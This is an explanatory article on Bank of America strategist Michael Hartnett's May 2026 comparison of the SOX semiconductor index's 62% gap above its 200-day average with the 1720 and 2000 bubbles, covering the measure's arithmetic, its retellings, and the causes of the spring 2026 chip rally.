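# Michael Hartnett's comparison of the 2026 chip-stock rally with the market peaks of 1720, 1929, 1987 and 2000

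## What Hartnett's note of May 2026 said

Michael Hartnett is the chief investment strategist at Bank of America. He and a small team write the Flow Show, a weekly note to the bank's clients about where investors are moving their money, how they are positioned and how prices are changing. In the 14 May 2026 edition, he reported that the SOX, an index of 30 large chip companies, stood 62% above its 200-day moving average. He thought only two peaks were comparable, the French stock market's in the Mississippi bubble of 1720 and the Nasdaq's in the dot-com bubble of 2000.

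An index's 200-day moving average is the mean of its closing prices over the last 200 trading days. The gap is the percentage by which the current price exceeds that average, so a wide gap means prices have risen quickly in recent months.

Hartnett did not write that chip stocks were about to crash. Several outlets repeated his comparison within days, and some turned it into that warning. His wording is short, so this section goes through it phrase by phrase after explaining what the index contains.

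### The SOX, and the fund that stands in for it

The SOX is the PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index, named after the Philadelphia Stock Exchange, which started it in December 1993 at a value of 200. The index split two-for-one in 1995 and had reached 4,605 by 2 May 2024, according to YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)*. Nasdaq now owns the exchange and runs the index. The index holds the 30 largest eligible companies by market value, according to Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026). Nasdaq picks the members once a year and resets their weights every quarter.

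The companies must trade in the United States but need not be American. *PHLX Semiconductor Sector*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reproduces the membership list for September 2024, which includes the Dutch equipment maker ASML alongside Intel, Broadcom and AMD. So the index includes firms that design chips, make them or build the machines for making them.

Larger companies count for more in the SOX, but only up to a limit. Nasdaq's *The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index (SOX) Consultation* (March 2024) proposed ceilings of 12% for the largest company, 10% for the second, 8% for the third and 4% for each of the rest. With ceilings like these, the top three could make up no more than 30% of the index at each reset, leaving at least 70% for the other 27. One company could not have produced the 62% alone, so many chip companies must have risen steeply together.

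The fund with the ticker SOXX tracks the NYSE Semiconductor Index, according to its fact sheet from iShares (2026), BlackRock's fund brand. Press reports often quote the fund as though it followed the SOX, a separate index with a similar purpose. The mistake may persist because the web address of one of iShares' own pages for the fund still contains the old PHLX name.

The mix-up makes little difference to Hartnett's measure. On 13 May, a day before his note, Advisor Perspectives' *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026) put SOXX at 62% above its 200-day average (and 34% above its 50-day average), and Hartnett gave the same 62% for the SOX. Undated figures cause more confusion, because the gap was changing quickly that spring. Shortly before the start of May, StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher* had put the SOX gap at 48%.

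### The sentence about chips

The passage that made the news is a few short lines labelled "The Price is Right". Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026), in *流动的盛宴* (a Chinese research site's title for the Flow Show), wrote that the SOX was "remarkably trading 62% above 200dma". They called this "comparable only to" the "French market at peak Mississippi bubble" and the "Nasdaq at peak dotcom bubble", and referred readers to a Table 2.

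The note then lists four symptoms. The first two are "exponential price action", meaning that prices were rising at an increasing rate, and market concentration, meaning that a few companies accounted for much of the market. The third is "collapsing vol", where vol is volatility, the size of day-to-day price swings. The last is "stocks bossing bond yields higher". People usually think of bond yields as moving stocks, because a higher yield makes bonds a better alternative and makes distant profits worth less today. According to an unsigned article on the site PWS, Hartnett meant that stocks were now pushing yields up. He may only have meant that higher yields weren't hurting stocks.

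The string ends with "why melt-up everyone's new base case…here we go". A melt-up is a fast rise driven largely by investors' fear of missing further gains, and a base case is what people expect if nothing unusual happens. So Hartnett offered his symptoms as the reason investors had come to expect a further rise. His wording is obviously sceptical, but he did not forecast a fall in chip stocks, let alone its date or size.

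Hartnett's advice to sell is mild and comes in a different paragraph, labelled "Peak June". He and his colleagues wrote that "bull capitulation into stocks & tech" (the last doubters giving in and buying) would probably be complete within weeks, and that early June looked "ripe for taking some off table". They linked this to a busy calendar that included an OPEC meeting on 7 June and the start of the football World Cup on 11 June. Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026), a trading firm's summary for clients, adds President Trump's 80th birthday on 14 June, a G7 summit on 15 June, and the Federal Reserve's first rate decision under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, on 17 June.

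The note also gave stronger reasons for caution. The bank's private clients held 65.7% of their money in stocks, the highest share ever, and 9.8% in cash, the lowest. The Bull & Bear Indicator, the bank's 0-to-10 gauge of investor optimism, had risen from 7.2 to 7.6, just below the 8 that the bank treats as a signal to sell. Consumer prices were rising at almost 4% a year, and Hartnett's team expected more than 5% by the November midterm elections unless the monthly increases slowed. The team wrote that over the past hundred years the S&P 500 had lost an average of 4% in the three months after inflation crossed 4%, and 7% in the six months after.

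Hartnett's case for trimming in early June rests on crowded positions and inflation, so it would look much the same without the 62% chip reading. He also thought investors were preparing to keep buying stocks and commodities into November, because few of them expected Warsh to raise rates in 2026. His explanation of how chips might fall out of favour was political. Voters' anger over living costs could force a campaign against inflation, which might drive a mass move out of chips and commodities. In Tickmill's version, that money goes into consumer stocks in 2027. Hartnett called it a "slow-burner", which suggests he was not describing an imminent crash.

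### The missing table

The comparison rests on Table 2, which the text version of the note omits, but other people have reported some of its numbers. PWS says in a heading that past bubbles peaked at 35% above the 200-day average, but doesn't list the bubbles included in that mean. It gives 55% for the Nasdaq Composite at its peak in March 2000 and describes the data as going back to 1700. The figure in circulation for France in 1720 is 73%.

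The obvious candidates for other rows are the Dow Jones index's peaks in 1929 and 1987, but neither PWS nor Tickmill gives a figure for them, and Hartnett's sentence mentions neither year. PWS's *Only 4% of the S&P 500 Is at New Highs* reports that he brought up 1929 about two weeks later, alongside Japan in 1989 and the Nasdaq in 2000, but he was comparing how few companies were leading the market, not moving averages.

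PWS places the SOX between the Nasdaq of 2000 and the France of 1720, "closer to the latter". The three known numbers show that this is wrong, since the SOX's 62% is seven points from the Nasdaq's 55% and eleven from France's 73%. The error matters because it directs readers to the older and stranger case, when the closer match is a technology-heavy American index that many living investors have owned.

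### What changed in the retelling

The PWS article similarly cuts the quotation itself, ending Hartnett's sentence at the Mississippi bubble, just before he mentions the Nasdaq. The article mentions the Nasdaq separately, so anyone who reads the whole piece will know there was a second precedent. But if the quotation is copied alone, Hartnett appears to have found nothing like the chip rally except an eighteenth-century paper-money scheme.

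The article's opening claim matters more: that history has recorded such a deviation "only twice before" and that the rally collapsed both times. Hartnett wrote "comparable only to" and pointed to a table of past peaks. He didn't write that no other index had ever deviated that far, and that seems unlikely to be true. An undated piece from the AI rally, SentimenTrader's *Technology reaches one of the most overbought conditions in history*, reports that a semiconductor index closed 60% above its 200-day average and that this had happened a few other times. A small index of chip stocks swings more than a whole national market, so the number of precedents depends a good deal on which indexes one counts.

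In the same article, the PWS writer warns that the gap is "not a timing signal" and treats it as a measure of fragility. These are sensible cautions, but neither appears in Hartnett's text.

Other outlets changed the claim in other ways. Market Briefs' *BofA's Top Strategist Says Take Some Stock Profits In Early June* (2026) left out 1720 and said that nothing like this had appeared since the Nasdaq's dot-com peak. It also said that Hartnett had come close to calling a market top, which fairly describes the June paragraph but not the chip sentence. Tickmill put the SOX reading under a heading about "bubble territory" and closed with a list of trades. One was to take profits in the most stretched chip and AI stocks, which turned Hartnett's "some off table" into a specific instruction about semiconductors. But Tickmill added that chip stocks need not collapse at once.

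### How Hartnett had used the measure before

Hartnett had used the 200-day average twice before he used it in the May note, both times while telling clients to stay invested.

*Semiconductor Mania Surges Past Dot-Com Bubble's Peak* (Cingari, 2024) reported that Hartnett put the SOX at 36% above its average in March 2024. The index had risen 150% since October 2022. Hartnett called the times "abnormal" because the stock market had gained 25% in five months. That had happened only ten times since the 1930s, normally during a recovery from recession or at the start of a bubble. In a television interview that month, he spoke of a "bubble mentality". Advisor Perspectives' *Markets Showing Signs of Bubble on Big Tech, Crypto Surge*, which carried the interview, also gave the counterargument that the biggest companies were much cheaper relative to their profits than the leaders of 2000 had been.

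Hartnett advised "cynical bullishness". He said investors should stay invested until the day before the Federal Reserve started to cut interest rates, and watch for extreme euphoria, which he expected when the S&P 500 reached 25 times expected earnings. The index was at 23 times when he wrote.

People who followed the bullish half of that did well. SOXX, the iShares fund, returned 18.5% in the year to September 2025 and 110% in the year to September 2026, so someone who bought six months after Hartnett's reading had about two and a half times their money two years later. These returns are for the fund, not the SOX itself, and iShares publishes them from September to September, so they don't line up exactly with the March reading. Technology shares fell to a low in April 2025 amid the American tariff announcements, but the 36% gap had not marked a lasting peak.

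He returned to the measure in September 2025, when his team averaged figures from the peaks of ten stock-market bubbles since 1900, according to Bloomberg's *BofA’s Hartnett Says Magnificent 7 Stock Bubble Is Still Growing*. (Particle's *BofA Says AI-Led Tech Surge Has Further Upside, Urges Barbell Hedge*, a machine-made summary, gives the same averages but for nine bubbles.) On average, prices had risen 244% from trough to peak and reached 58 times the previous year's profits, and the gap was 29%. The Magnificent Seven, the group of large American technology companies that includes Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, had gained 223% since March 2023, traded at 39 times profits and had a gap of 20%. Because all three figures were below the averages, Hartnett concluded that the group had "more to go".

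"More to go" was a bullish headline for a study in which two of the three measures left little room for further gains. Going from a 223% gain to a 244% gain takes a further rise of only about 6.5%. Widening the gap from 20% to 29% takes about 7.5%, if the average doesn't change. Only the price-earnings ratio left much room, since prices could have risen by nearly half on unchanged profits before it reached 58.

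*Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) reports that Hartnett also warned against leaving even a market one believes to be a bubble, because prices tend to rise most steeply near the end. It puts the average length of the ten bubbles at a little over two and a half years. As a hedge, Hartnett suggested also owning something cheap and unpopular, such as British shares or energy companies.

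By 17 May 2026 the Magnificent Seven were up just 5% for the year, as Tom Lee pointed out in Fundstrat's *Early Week Stock Surge Retreats* (2026). Chip stocks rose steeply instead, in what may have been the last stretch of the rally.

Here are the readings in order of size:

| Index or group | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| French market | 1720 peak | 73% |
| SOX | May 2026 | 62% |
| Nasdaq Composite | March 2000 peak | 55% |
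| SOX | March 2024 | 36% |
| Average of past bubbles, from coverage of the May 2026 note | At their peaks | 35% |
| Average of ten bubbles since 1900, from the 2025 study | At their peaks | 29% |
| Magnificent Seven | September 2025 | 20% |

The two averages in the table don't match, and nobody has explained why. A longer list of bubbles might account for most of the difference, though this is a guess. For example, adding one case of 73% to ten that average 29% gives a mean of 33%.

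The March 2024 row doesn't fit a simple rule. At 36%, the SOX was already above the average bubble peak, whichever average is used, yet chip investors went on to make large gains for more than two years. If the May 2026 reading was a warning, it must be because 62% is so much larger than 36%, and Hartnett names only two precedents of that size.

### The argument people took from it

Put the note together with its retellings and one gets an argument that chip stocks were heading for a crash. It needs four premises:

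1. The gap measures excess, so that a price far above its average has outrun what the companies are worth.
2. France in 1720 and the Nasdaq in 2000 are fair comparisons for chip stocks in 2026.
3. Both of those markets went on to crash.
4. Gaps this large rarely occur without a crash afterwards.

Hartnett largely assumed that the gap measures excess. He had used it in 2025 as one of three gauges of how far a bubble had progressed, and "remarkably" is not a neutral word. But the calculation does not include profits. In 2025 he partly made up for this by giving a price-earnings ratio alongside the gap, which he did not do in the May sentence about chips.

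Hartnett explicitly compared the size of the gap and the symptoms that came with it. He did not argue that a chipmaker in 2026 had finances like those of a French colonial trading company, or that investors bought shares in the two for similar reasons.

Hartnett implied that both markets crashed by using the words "peak" and "bubble", and the PWS article gave the figures. Mississippi Company shares fell from 10,000 livres to 1,000 within about a year, and the Nasdaq lost 78% in two and a half years. Nobody disputes the crashes, but they are less informative than they sound, because Hartnett chose his precedents from the peaks of famous bubbles, and a peak only becomes famous if the market then falls a long way.

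Hartnett never claimed that large gaps between an index and its average rarely end harmlessly. That claim would turn a striking coincidence into a forecast, and a table of bubble peaks couldn't support it, because it leaves out the times when an index rose far above its average and nothing terrible followed. Commentators made the claim instead. A day before the note came out, Advisor Perspectives said that every parabolic rally in chip stocks in modern memory had "ended the same way". Mark Newton, head of technical strategy at Fundstrat, also thought chip stocks were a poor bet that week, but he described their record differently. He said that when their momentum had got this high in the past, they had gone "sideways or down".

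## What the distance above a 200-day average measures

The gap between an index and its 200-day average is calculated only from past prices, so it shows how much the index has risen and how recently. Judging whether the index has risen too much requires other information, yet the first premise of the crash argument is that the gap measures excess.

### The calculation

The formula is:

gap = price / average − 1

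If an index stands at 162 and its last 200 closing prices average 100, the gap is 0.62, or 62%. Each trading day the newest price enters the average and the oldest drops out, so:

daily change in the average = (today's price − the price 200 trading days ago) / 200

Suppose the price dropping out is 80. The average then rises by (162 − 80) / 200, or 0.41 points. It will keep rising at about that pace as long as the index trades far above the prices dropping out, even if the index has stopped climbing.

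Zakamulin (2017) shows that every trading rule of this type amounts to a weighted average of past price changes, and that the rules differ only in their weights. In the distance between the price and its 200-day average, the latest daily change has a weight of 199/200, the one before it 198/200, and so on down to 1/200. A point that the index gained yesterday therefore adds almost a full point to the distance, while a point gained 100 days ago adds about half a point.

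The gap is thus closely related to momentum, the change in price over a period. Corey Hoffstein of Newfound Research notes that momentum weights all price changes in the period equally, so a price-minus-average measure should react faster to large, recent moves. Levine and Pedersen (2016) show in *Which Trend Is Your Friend?* that momentum and moving-average measures are equivalent in their most general forms.

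### Two rallies with the same reading

Because recent gains count for more, very different rallies can produce the same gap.

Take an index that grows at a constant percentage rate. Let x be its log gain over 200 days, meaning the natural logarithm of the last price divided by the first. Averaging the prices along that curve gives:

price / average ≈ x / (1 − e^−x)

For a gap of 62%, the right-hand side must equal 1.62, so x ≈ 1.06. That is a rise of about 188% in 200 trading days, or roughly 0.5% per trading day for more than nine months.

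Another index sits at 100 for 168 days and then climbs in a straight line to 170 over the next 32. Its 200 prices average 105.8, and 170 / 105.8 is 1.61, so the gap is about 61%. This index has gained 70% and the other has nearly tripled, yet their readings are a percentage point apart. Because of the weights, about 92% of the points gained in the short climb count towards the distance from the average, against 59% in the long climb.

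The SOX looked much more like the sprinter. Its rally began on 30 March, 32 trading days before Hartnett's note. The steady climber would be about 14% above its 50-day average, and the sprinter about 38%. *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* puts the SOXX fund 34% above its 50-day average in May, and Bespoke's *Documenting the Rally* gives 33% for the SOX itself. Unlike the sprinter, the SOX had not been flat beforehand. It had gained about 18% in the six months to early April, according to PortfoliosLab's *^SOX vs. ^GSPC* (2026), but a few weeks of buying still produced most of the 62%.

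So two markets can be similarly far above their 200-day averages even if one rose steeply for most of a year and the other rose sharply for only a month and a half.

To stay 62% above its 200-day average, a steadily climbing index must rise by 188% every 200 days, almost quadrupling in a year. If growth slows, even to a rate that is still high, the gap shrinks. Any very wide gap is therefore almost certain to narrow before long. A chart on which every past spike has come back down mostly reflects this arithmetic and isn't evidence that prices fell.

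### What the calculation leaves out

A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they will pay more for the same profits. The gap doesn't show which of these caused the rise. If analysts' profit forecasts for chip companies had also risen to 62% above their own 200-day average, the ratio of price to expected profits would have stayed about the same, but the gap would still have been 62%.

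One chip stock can be further above its 200-day average than another and still have a much lower price relative to expected profits. Benzinga's *Micron, Marvell and Arm Stock Charts Flash The Same Warning*, written after the SOXX gap had peaked in early June 2026, put the memory maker Micron about 160% above its 200-day average and the chip designer Arm about 130% above. But Micron traded at 9.8 times the profits analysts expected over the next year and Arm at more than 159 times, so an investor was paying about sixteen times as much for a dollar of Arm's expected profits.

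Micron wasn't necessarily cheap. Memory profits rise and fall with the price of memory, so a low multiple of peak profits can be a high multiple of normal ones. Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks' Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026) reported that some professionals took Micron's low valuation, by then about eight times expected earnings, as a warning that its revenues and profits had peaked. That is a real argument about excess, but it is based on the memory business and doesn't depend on the 160% figure.

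A wide gap can appear when prices are low as well as at a peak. Bespoke found that the SOX had previously stood as far as 33% above its 50-day average only in December 1998, March 2000 and November 2002. March 2000 was the dot-com peak. November 2002 came after a crash in which the Nasdaq had lost more than three-quarters of its value, and chip stocks were rebounding. A rebound like this opens a wide gap above the 50-day average more easily than above the 200-day average, which would still have included many higher prices from earlier in 2002.

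### Why some traders read a wide gap as good news

Many professionals who use moving averages treat a price above its average as a reason to buy. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) gives a standard version of this rule, with an example that signals a purchase only once the price is 20% above its 50-day average. SOXX would have easily met that condition in mid-May. The rule gives the same signal at 34% above the average as at 21%.

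*Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part I* (2014) describes a common rule of thumb that combines the two readings. Under this rule, a larger gap strengthens the buy signal up to a point, after which the stock may be "over-bought" and the trader should place a small order to sell. The rule does not specify that point, so each trader has to decide what counts as a large gap.

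Researchers disagree about the psychology too, partly because they measure different things. Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *Stock Return Predictability*, studied individual American stocks and divided a 21-day average by a 200-day one. They argue that investors are too attached to the 200-day average, so they don't bid a price up enough when good news lifts it well above that average. If they are right, a wide gap is a sign of too little enthusiasm. Ko, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Short-Term Moving Average Distance and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, compared recent prices with a 10-day average and concluded that investors overreact to striking price moves.

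Neither result settles anything about an index of 30 chip companies, and what happens after extreme readings has to be checked against data. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat the gap as excess by definition. The same gap is consistent with investors having paid too much or too little.

Avramov and colleagues also chose a 21-day average for the numerator of their ratio because they considered a single day's price too noisy. On their measure, the steady climber stands about 53% above its long average and the sprinter only 40%, whereas the two rallies look tied on Hartnett's. His version uses the latest price alone, so it is more sensitive to a burst of buying in the final weeks.

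### How a gap closes

The obvious way for a gap to close is for the price to drop. If the index returned to its average at once, before the average had time to move, the fall would be:

fall = gap / (1 + gap)

| Gap | Fall needed to reach the average at once |
|---|---|
| 55% (Nasdaq, 2000) | 35% |
| 62% (SOX, May 2026) | 38% |
| 73% (France, 1720) | 42% |

An index 62% above its average would have to fall about 38%, not 62%, to return to that level. That would be a large loss, but the figure is neither a forecast nor a limit. In March 2000, a 35% fall would have returned the Nasdaq to its average, but it eventually lost 78%. The average itself had turned down long before the index hit bottom.

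The gap can also close without a fall in the index. If the sprinting index stays at 170, each new price of 170 replaces an old price of 100, and the average rises by 0.35 points a day. The gap narrows to about 52% after 18 trading days and 21% after 100. Within 200 days, every price in the average is 170 and the gap is zero. The steady climber's gap closes faster at first, reaching about 13% after 100 days at a constant price, because the older prices still in its average are closer to its final price.

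In practice the two usually happen together. If the sprinter slid in a straight line from 170 and met its rising average 84 trading days later, about four months, the fall would be 26%. If the slide took twice as long, the fall would be less than 6%. How much holders lose depends heavily on how quickly the price falls back to its average, which can't be determined from the size of the gap.

Gaps between the S&P 500 and its 200-day average have closed both because the index fell and because the average rose. The Reformed Broker's *How high above the 200-day can the S&P 500 get?* (2020) relays an analysis by Jon Krinsky, then at the brokerage Baycrest Partners. The index was 14% above its average by mid-1995 and often exceeded that level in the following years. It fell back to the average many times, but at other times it moved sideways or kept rising.

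The SOX closed at 13,917 on 3 June 2026 and 14,026 on 30 June, with a one-day fall of 10.3% in between, according to Xtollo's *Whiplash Without Direction* (2026). The price had barely changed between those two dates, but the 200-day average had risen as several weeks of much higher prices entered it.

### Allowing for volatility

A gap of 62% would be far more unusual in the S&P 500 than in the SOX. Chip stocks swing widely, and they tend to move together because they depend on many of the same customers. In a June 2026 list of large companies, ByteTree's *Flying on Semiconductors* put annual volatility at 79% for Micron and 72% for AMD, against 19% for Procter & Gamble and 14% for Berkshire Hathaway. An index of many kinds of companies, such as the S&P 500, swings less because some of its stocks rise while others fall.

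Annual volatility is the standard deviation of an index's returns, scaled to a year. If daily changes were independent, the weights described earlier would make the typical gap, above or below the average, about half of annual volatility. PortfoliosLab's ten-year volatility figures, taken in early April before most of the rally, are 33.5% for the SOX and 18.0% for the S&P 500, so typical gaps would be about 17% and 9%. Growth also lifts an index above its average. An index rising steadily at the SOX's ten-year pace of 27.8% a year would stay about 10% above its average, and one rising at the S&P 500's 12.3% would stay about 5% above.

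Real prices trend and jump more than this simple model allows, but it justifies a rough correction:

volatility-adjusted gap = gap / usual annual volatility

The table applies the ten-year volatilities to the two SOX readings that Hartnett published and to the S&P 500 readings that Krinsky found notable.

| Index and date | Gap | Usual annual volatility | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX, May 2026 | 62% | 33.5% | 1.85 |
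| SOX, March 2024 | 36% | 33.5% | 1.08 |
| S&P 500, late 1990s | 15% | 18.0% | 0.83 |
| S&P 500, January 2018 | 14% | 18.0% | 0.78 |
| S&P 500, January 2020 | 11% | 18.0% | 0.61 |

In May 2026 the SOX stood 62% above its 200-day average, about four times the S&P 500's reading in the late 1990s. Adjusted for volatility, the SOX reading is a little over twice the S&P 500's. The S&P 500 would have to stand about 33% above its average to match it, more than double the readings that made news in 2018 and 2020. Volatility therefore accounts for much of the 62%, but the adjusted reading is still extreme.

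Comparing the indexes in the same month gives a similar answer. In May, Bespoke put the S&P 500 at 7% above its 50-day average and the SOX at 33% above its own. The SOX's gap was nearly five times as large, or about two and a half times as large after dividing each gap by the index's volatility.

The match with the Nasdaq weakens more under the correction. PortfoliosLab's *^SOX vs. ^NDX* gives a five-year volatility of 22.6% for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, and 35.9% for the SOX. Dividing by those figures turns the Nasdaq's 55% in 2000 into 2.4 and the SOX's 62% into 1.7, which reverses their order. This is only a rough guide, because Hartnett used the broader Nasdaq Composite and the market of the 1990s may have been more volatile than today's. But the SOX would be the more extreme case only if the Nasdaq's usual volatility at the time was above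 about 32%.

The adjusted gap depends on the period used to measure "usual" volatility. With one-year volatility of 40.3%, which includes the upheaval over tariffs in April 2025, the SOX's adjusted gap drops to 1.54. AlphaQuery's *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF (SOXQ)* (2026) supports the lower ten-year volatility figure, showing that a fund that follows the SOX had volatility of 32.9% over the 180 days to 20 February.

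Current volatility is a poor substitute. Xtollo put the SOX's ten-day volatility in the mid-30s until early May and at nearly 95% on 18 June, a month in which the S&P 500's was 17.3%, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026). Dividing 62% by 95% gives 0.65, which would make the chip rally look tamer than the S&P 500 of January 2018 simply because the market had become frightening. (The mid-30s are also about normal for the SOX, so the "collapsing vol" in Hartnett's list of symptoms is hard to find in chip stocks themselves.)

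### Monthly and patchy prices

All of this assumes a closing price for every trading day. Price histories that go back centuries often have fewer, and a "200-day" average computed from sparser prices can differ a good deal from one computed from daily closes, as can the distance above it.

The nearest monthly equivalent of a 200-day average is an average of about ten month-end prices. For the sprinting index, whose gap was 61% with daily prices, the monthly version gives 55% if the peak falls on the last day of a month. If the last month-end came ten trading days before the peak, the highest monthly reading up to the peak is 41%. Monthly prices therefore tend to understate a short, steep rally, by an amount that depends on when in the month the peak falls. They understate a long, steady climb less.

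Patchy records can instead raise the figure. If a price list appeared twice a week, its last 200 entries would cover nearly two years, so their average would include much older prices. For an index that had grown at the steady climber's rate throughout, the calculated gap would be about 185%, compared with a true 200-day gap of 62%. Filling the missing days with the last known price avoids most of this error, although the average then lags slightly in a rising market.

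Measured volatility also depends on how often prices are sampled. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) put the S&P 500's ten-year volatility at 15.1% using monthly values, against PortfoliosLab's 18.0%. The two periods end about four months apart, which probably explains only a little of the difference. Comparing an old market's volatility-adjusted gap with another market's would require volatility figures calculated from prices of the same frequency.

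These problems don't affect the Nasdaq figure for 2000, because daily closes exist. The 73% figure for France could be too high or too low, depending on how often its source recorded prices and how someone filled in the missing ones.

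## Why chip stocks rose so fast in spring 2026

The SOX rose 69% in 32 trading days, from a close of 7,142 on 30 March 2026 to 12,074 on 14 May, the date of Hartnett's note. A shortage of memory chips was raising the industry's profits very quickly, but it had begun months before the rally. The rally's timing had more to do with the end of a panic in March. By May, investors were also crowding into a few memory companies.

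### From panic to a record run

Chip investors had two big worries in March. The United States was at war with Iran, with oil at about $100 a barrel, and Google had just publicised TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model holds in memory while it works. Investors feared that it could cut the need for that memory to a sixth. The SOX fell 4.8% on 26 March and Micron fell 7%, according to Yuanta Bank's *科技股集體估值修正，無礙 AI 長多格局* (2026). (The TurboQuant paper had been public for eleven months by then, as the blog quinnweb points out.)

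On 30 March the index lost another 4.2% and Micron another 10%, according to *財富管理日報* (2026), a daily summary from Taiwan's Cathay United Bank. StockCharts puts the total fall from the February high at more than 16%.

The next day Iran's president signalled that he was open to ceasefire talks, and President Trump said he expected American operations to end within two or three weeks. Cathay United Bank reported that the SOX jumped 6.2%. The index then rose on each of the next 17 trading days. It passed 8,890 on 10 April (Xu, 2026, *Market watching on the eve of US-Iran talks, US stocks mixed*) and 10,514 on 24 April.

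That run of 18 daily gains was the longest on record, according to Benzinga (2026). Opening Bell Daily notes that the SOXX fund's previous longest run, 15 days in 2014, returned only about 7%, while the first 17 days of the 2026 run returned 42%. StockCharts called the SOX's 41% gain over the four weeks to 24 April the index's best rally since the dot-com peak of March 2000.

Some of the rise was recovery. The SOX had dropped 16% from its February high, so it needed a 19% gain to get back there, and it was above that high by about 10 April. By mid-May it was up 69% from the low of the panic but roughly 42% from the February high, which is still a huge rise for three months.

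The index was more volatile in May. On 12 May it fell as much as 6.8% during the day before recovering part of the loss, according to The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026). Two days later it closed at 12,073.78, according to Yang's *AI-Concept Stocks Drive US Stocks to Close Higher* (2026). The chip start-up Cerebras rose 68% that day, its first day of trading.

On 18 May the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached a 15-month high and Micron fell 6%, according to Financial News' *Dow rebounds alone as Treasury yields rise; NVIDIA falls 1.7%* (2026). If Hartnett meant that higher yields no longer hurt stocks, this selling contradicted him within a week of his remark. The SOX still ended the month higher, at 12,829, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*, though the figure's date appears to be 29 May.

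### Whether the rise was parabolic

A parabolic rise is one whose percentage rate of gain itself increases. Lance Roberts of the investment firm RIA Advisors, writing in Advisor Perspectives in May, called the chip rally "textbook parabolic" and said its slope had steepened in each successive month. The closing levels above make it possible to check:

| Period | SOX at the end | Gain | Trading days | Average daily gain |
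|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March to 10 April | 8,890 | 24.5% | 8 | 2.8% |
| 10 to 24 April | 10,514 | 18.3% | 10 | 1.7% |
| 24 April to 14 May | 12,074 | 14.8% | 14 | 1.0% |
| 14 to 29 May | 12,829 | 6.3% | 10 | 0.6% |

The index's rate of gain fell in each successive period. Even in index points, the average daily rise fell from about 218 in the first period to 76 in the last. The rebound on 31 March raises the first period's average, but without that day the index still gained about 2.3% a day up to 10 April.

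Monthly returns don't support the claim either. SMH, a chip fund run by VanEck, lost 0.4% in February and 5.7% in March, then gained 29.3% in April and 17.5% in May, according to Convex Trade's *Semiconductors (SMH) in 2026*. The price turned sharply upward at the end of March, but the rise slowed in May. "Exponential price action", the first of Hartnett's symptoms, was therefore a poor description of the index by the time he wrote, though it suits some individual stocks better.

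### Micron, AMD and SK Hynix

Opening Bell Daily reported that Micron's shares rose from $370 to $747 in the four weeks to about 8 May. The shares ended April at about $517 and May at about $970, as calculated from the May and year-to-date gains in AllMind AI's *Why Micron Technology Stock Skyrocketed 87.8% Last Month*.

Micron's rise did speed up, from about 40% in April, which the shares began at $370, to 88% in May. They rose about 45% in the first six trading days of May, barely moved for two weeks, and then rose 29% in the last four days of the month. On 26 May they gained 19% and closed at $895.88, according to Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*.

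AMD, which designs processors, rose earlier. By 24 April it had gained 70% for the month, which Benzinga called its best month since January 2001. Nearly half of that gain came in the final week. Even Keel News (2026) reported that AMD rose 12% on 24 April without any news of its own, because investors expected it to benefit from the demand for AI servers that had just raised Intel's share price. By 26 May its shares were at $503.62.

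SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker whose shares trade in Seoul, rose 78.6% in May and passed a market value of $1 trillion in the last week of the month. It cannot have contributed to the SOX's 62% reading, though accounts of the chip rally often mention it, because the index accepts only companies that trade in the United States. quinnweb says that SK Hynix filed confidentially for an American listing on 24 March. By 14 August, 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌1.21%* (2026) was quoting its moves during New York trading hours, so it probably listed there between those dates.

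Nvidia, the largest company in the SOX, was one of its slower-rising stocks. It rose 26% between 30 March and 24 April, while the index rose 47%. With a weight of just over 10%, Nvidia would have contributed only about three of the 47 percentage points. The rest came from other stocks, including Intel, which gained more than 80% in April, and Texas Instruments, whose shares had their best reaction to an earnings report since 2000.

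### How unusual the winners were

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian and a former finance professor, measured how far apart the returns on different stocks had become. In Acadian's *The whirlwind is upon us*, he used the MSCI All Country World Index, a broad index of the world's stock markets, and calculated the spread of returns for each of the 377 months from January 1995 to May 2026. His measure, dispersion, is a standard deviation in which larger companies count for more:

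dispersion = √( Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ − R)² )

Here wᵢ is a stock's share of the index at the end of the previous month, Rᵢ is its return and R is the return on the whole index. If every stock rose 5%, dispersion would be zero. These are the five highest months:

| Month | Dispersion |
|---|---|
| December 1999 | 18.2% |
| February 2000 | 15.9% |
| May 2026 | 15.6% |
| April 2026 | 15.0% |
| April 2009 | 14.8% |
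| Average, 1995–2026 | 7.6% |

Micron and SK Hynix made up 1.1% of the world index at the start of May but produced 17% of its return that month. Using more than 800,000 observations, Lamont ranked every monthly contribution by a stock with a weight of 1% or less. Micron's May contribution was the largest and SK Hynix's was the fourth largest.

The two companies also account for about 28% of May's total variance (the square of dispersion), calculated from their weights and returns. Without them, dispersion would have been about 13%, too low for the top five but still far above average. So returns in the rest of the market were unusually spread out as well, and the comparison with 1999–2000 doesn't depend entirely on two stocks.

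The comparison depends on how one interprets high dispersion. The same table includes April 2009, when stocks were at the start of a long recovery. Lamont calls dispersion a minor symptom of a bubble. He points out that winners and losers also moved far apart when investors learned of a working COVID vaccine in November 2020, and that the gaps kept widening in the following months because the news was real. The technology winners of December 1999, however, later gave back their gains. Dispersion looks the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing what investors had learned about chip companies by April 2026.

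### The memory shortage

AI servers use two main kinds of memory. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off, while NAND, or flash, stores data permanently. Manufacturers also stack DRAM chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to AI processors much faster than ordinary DRAM does.

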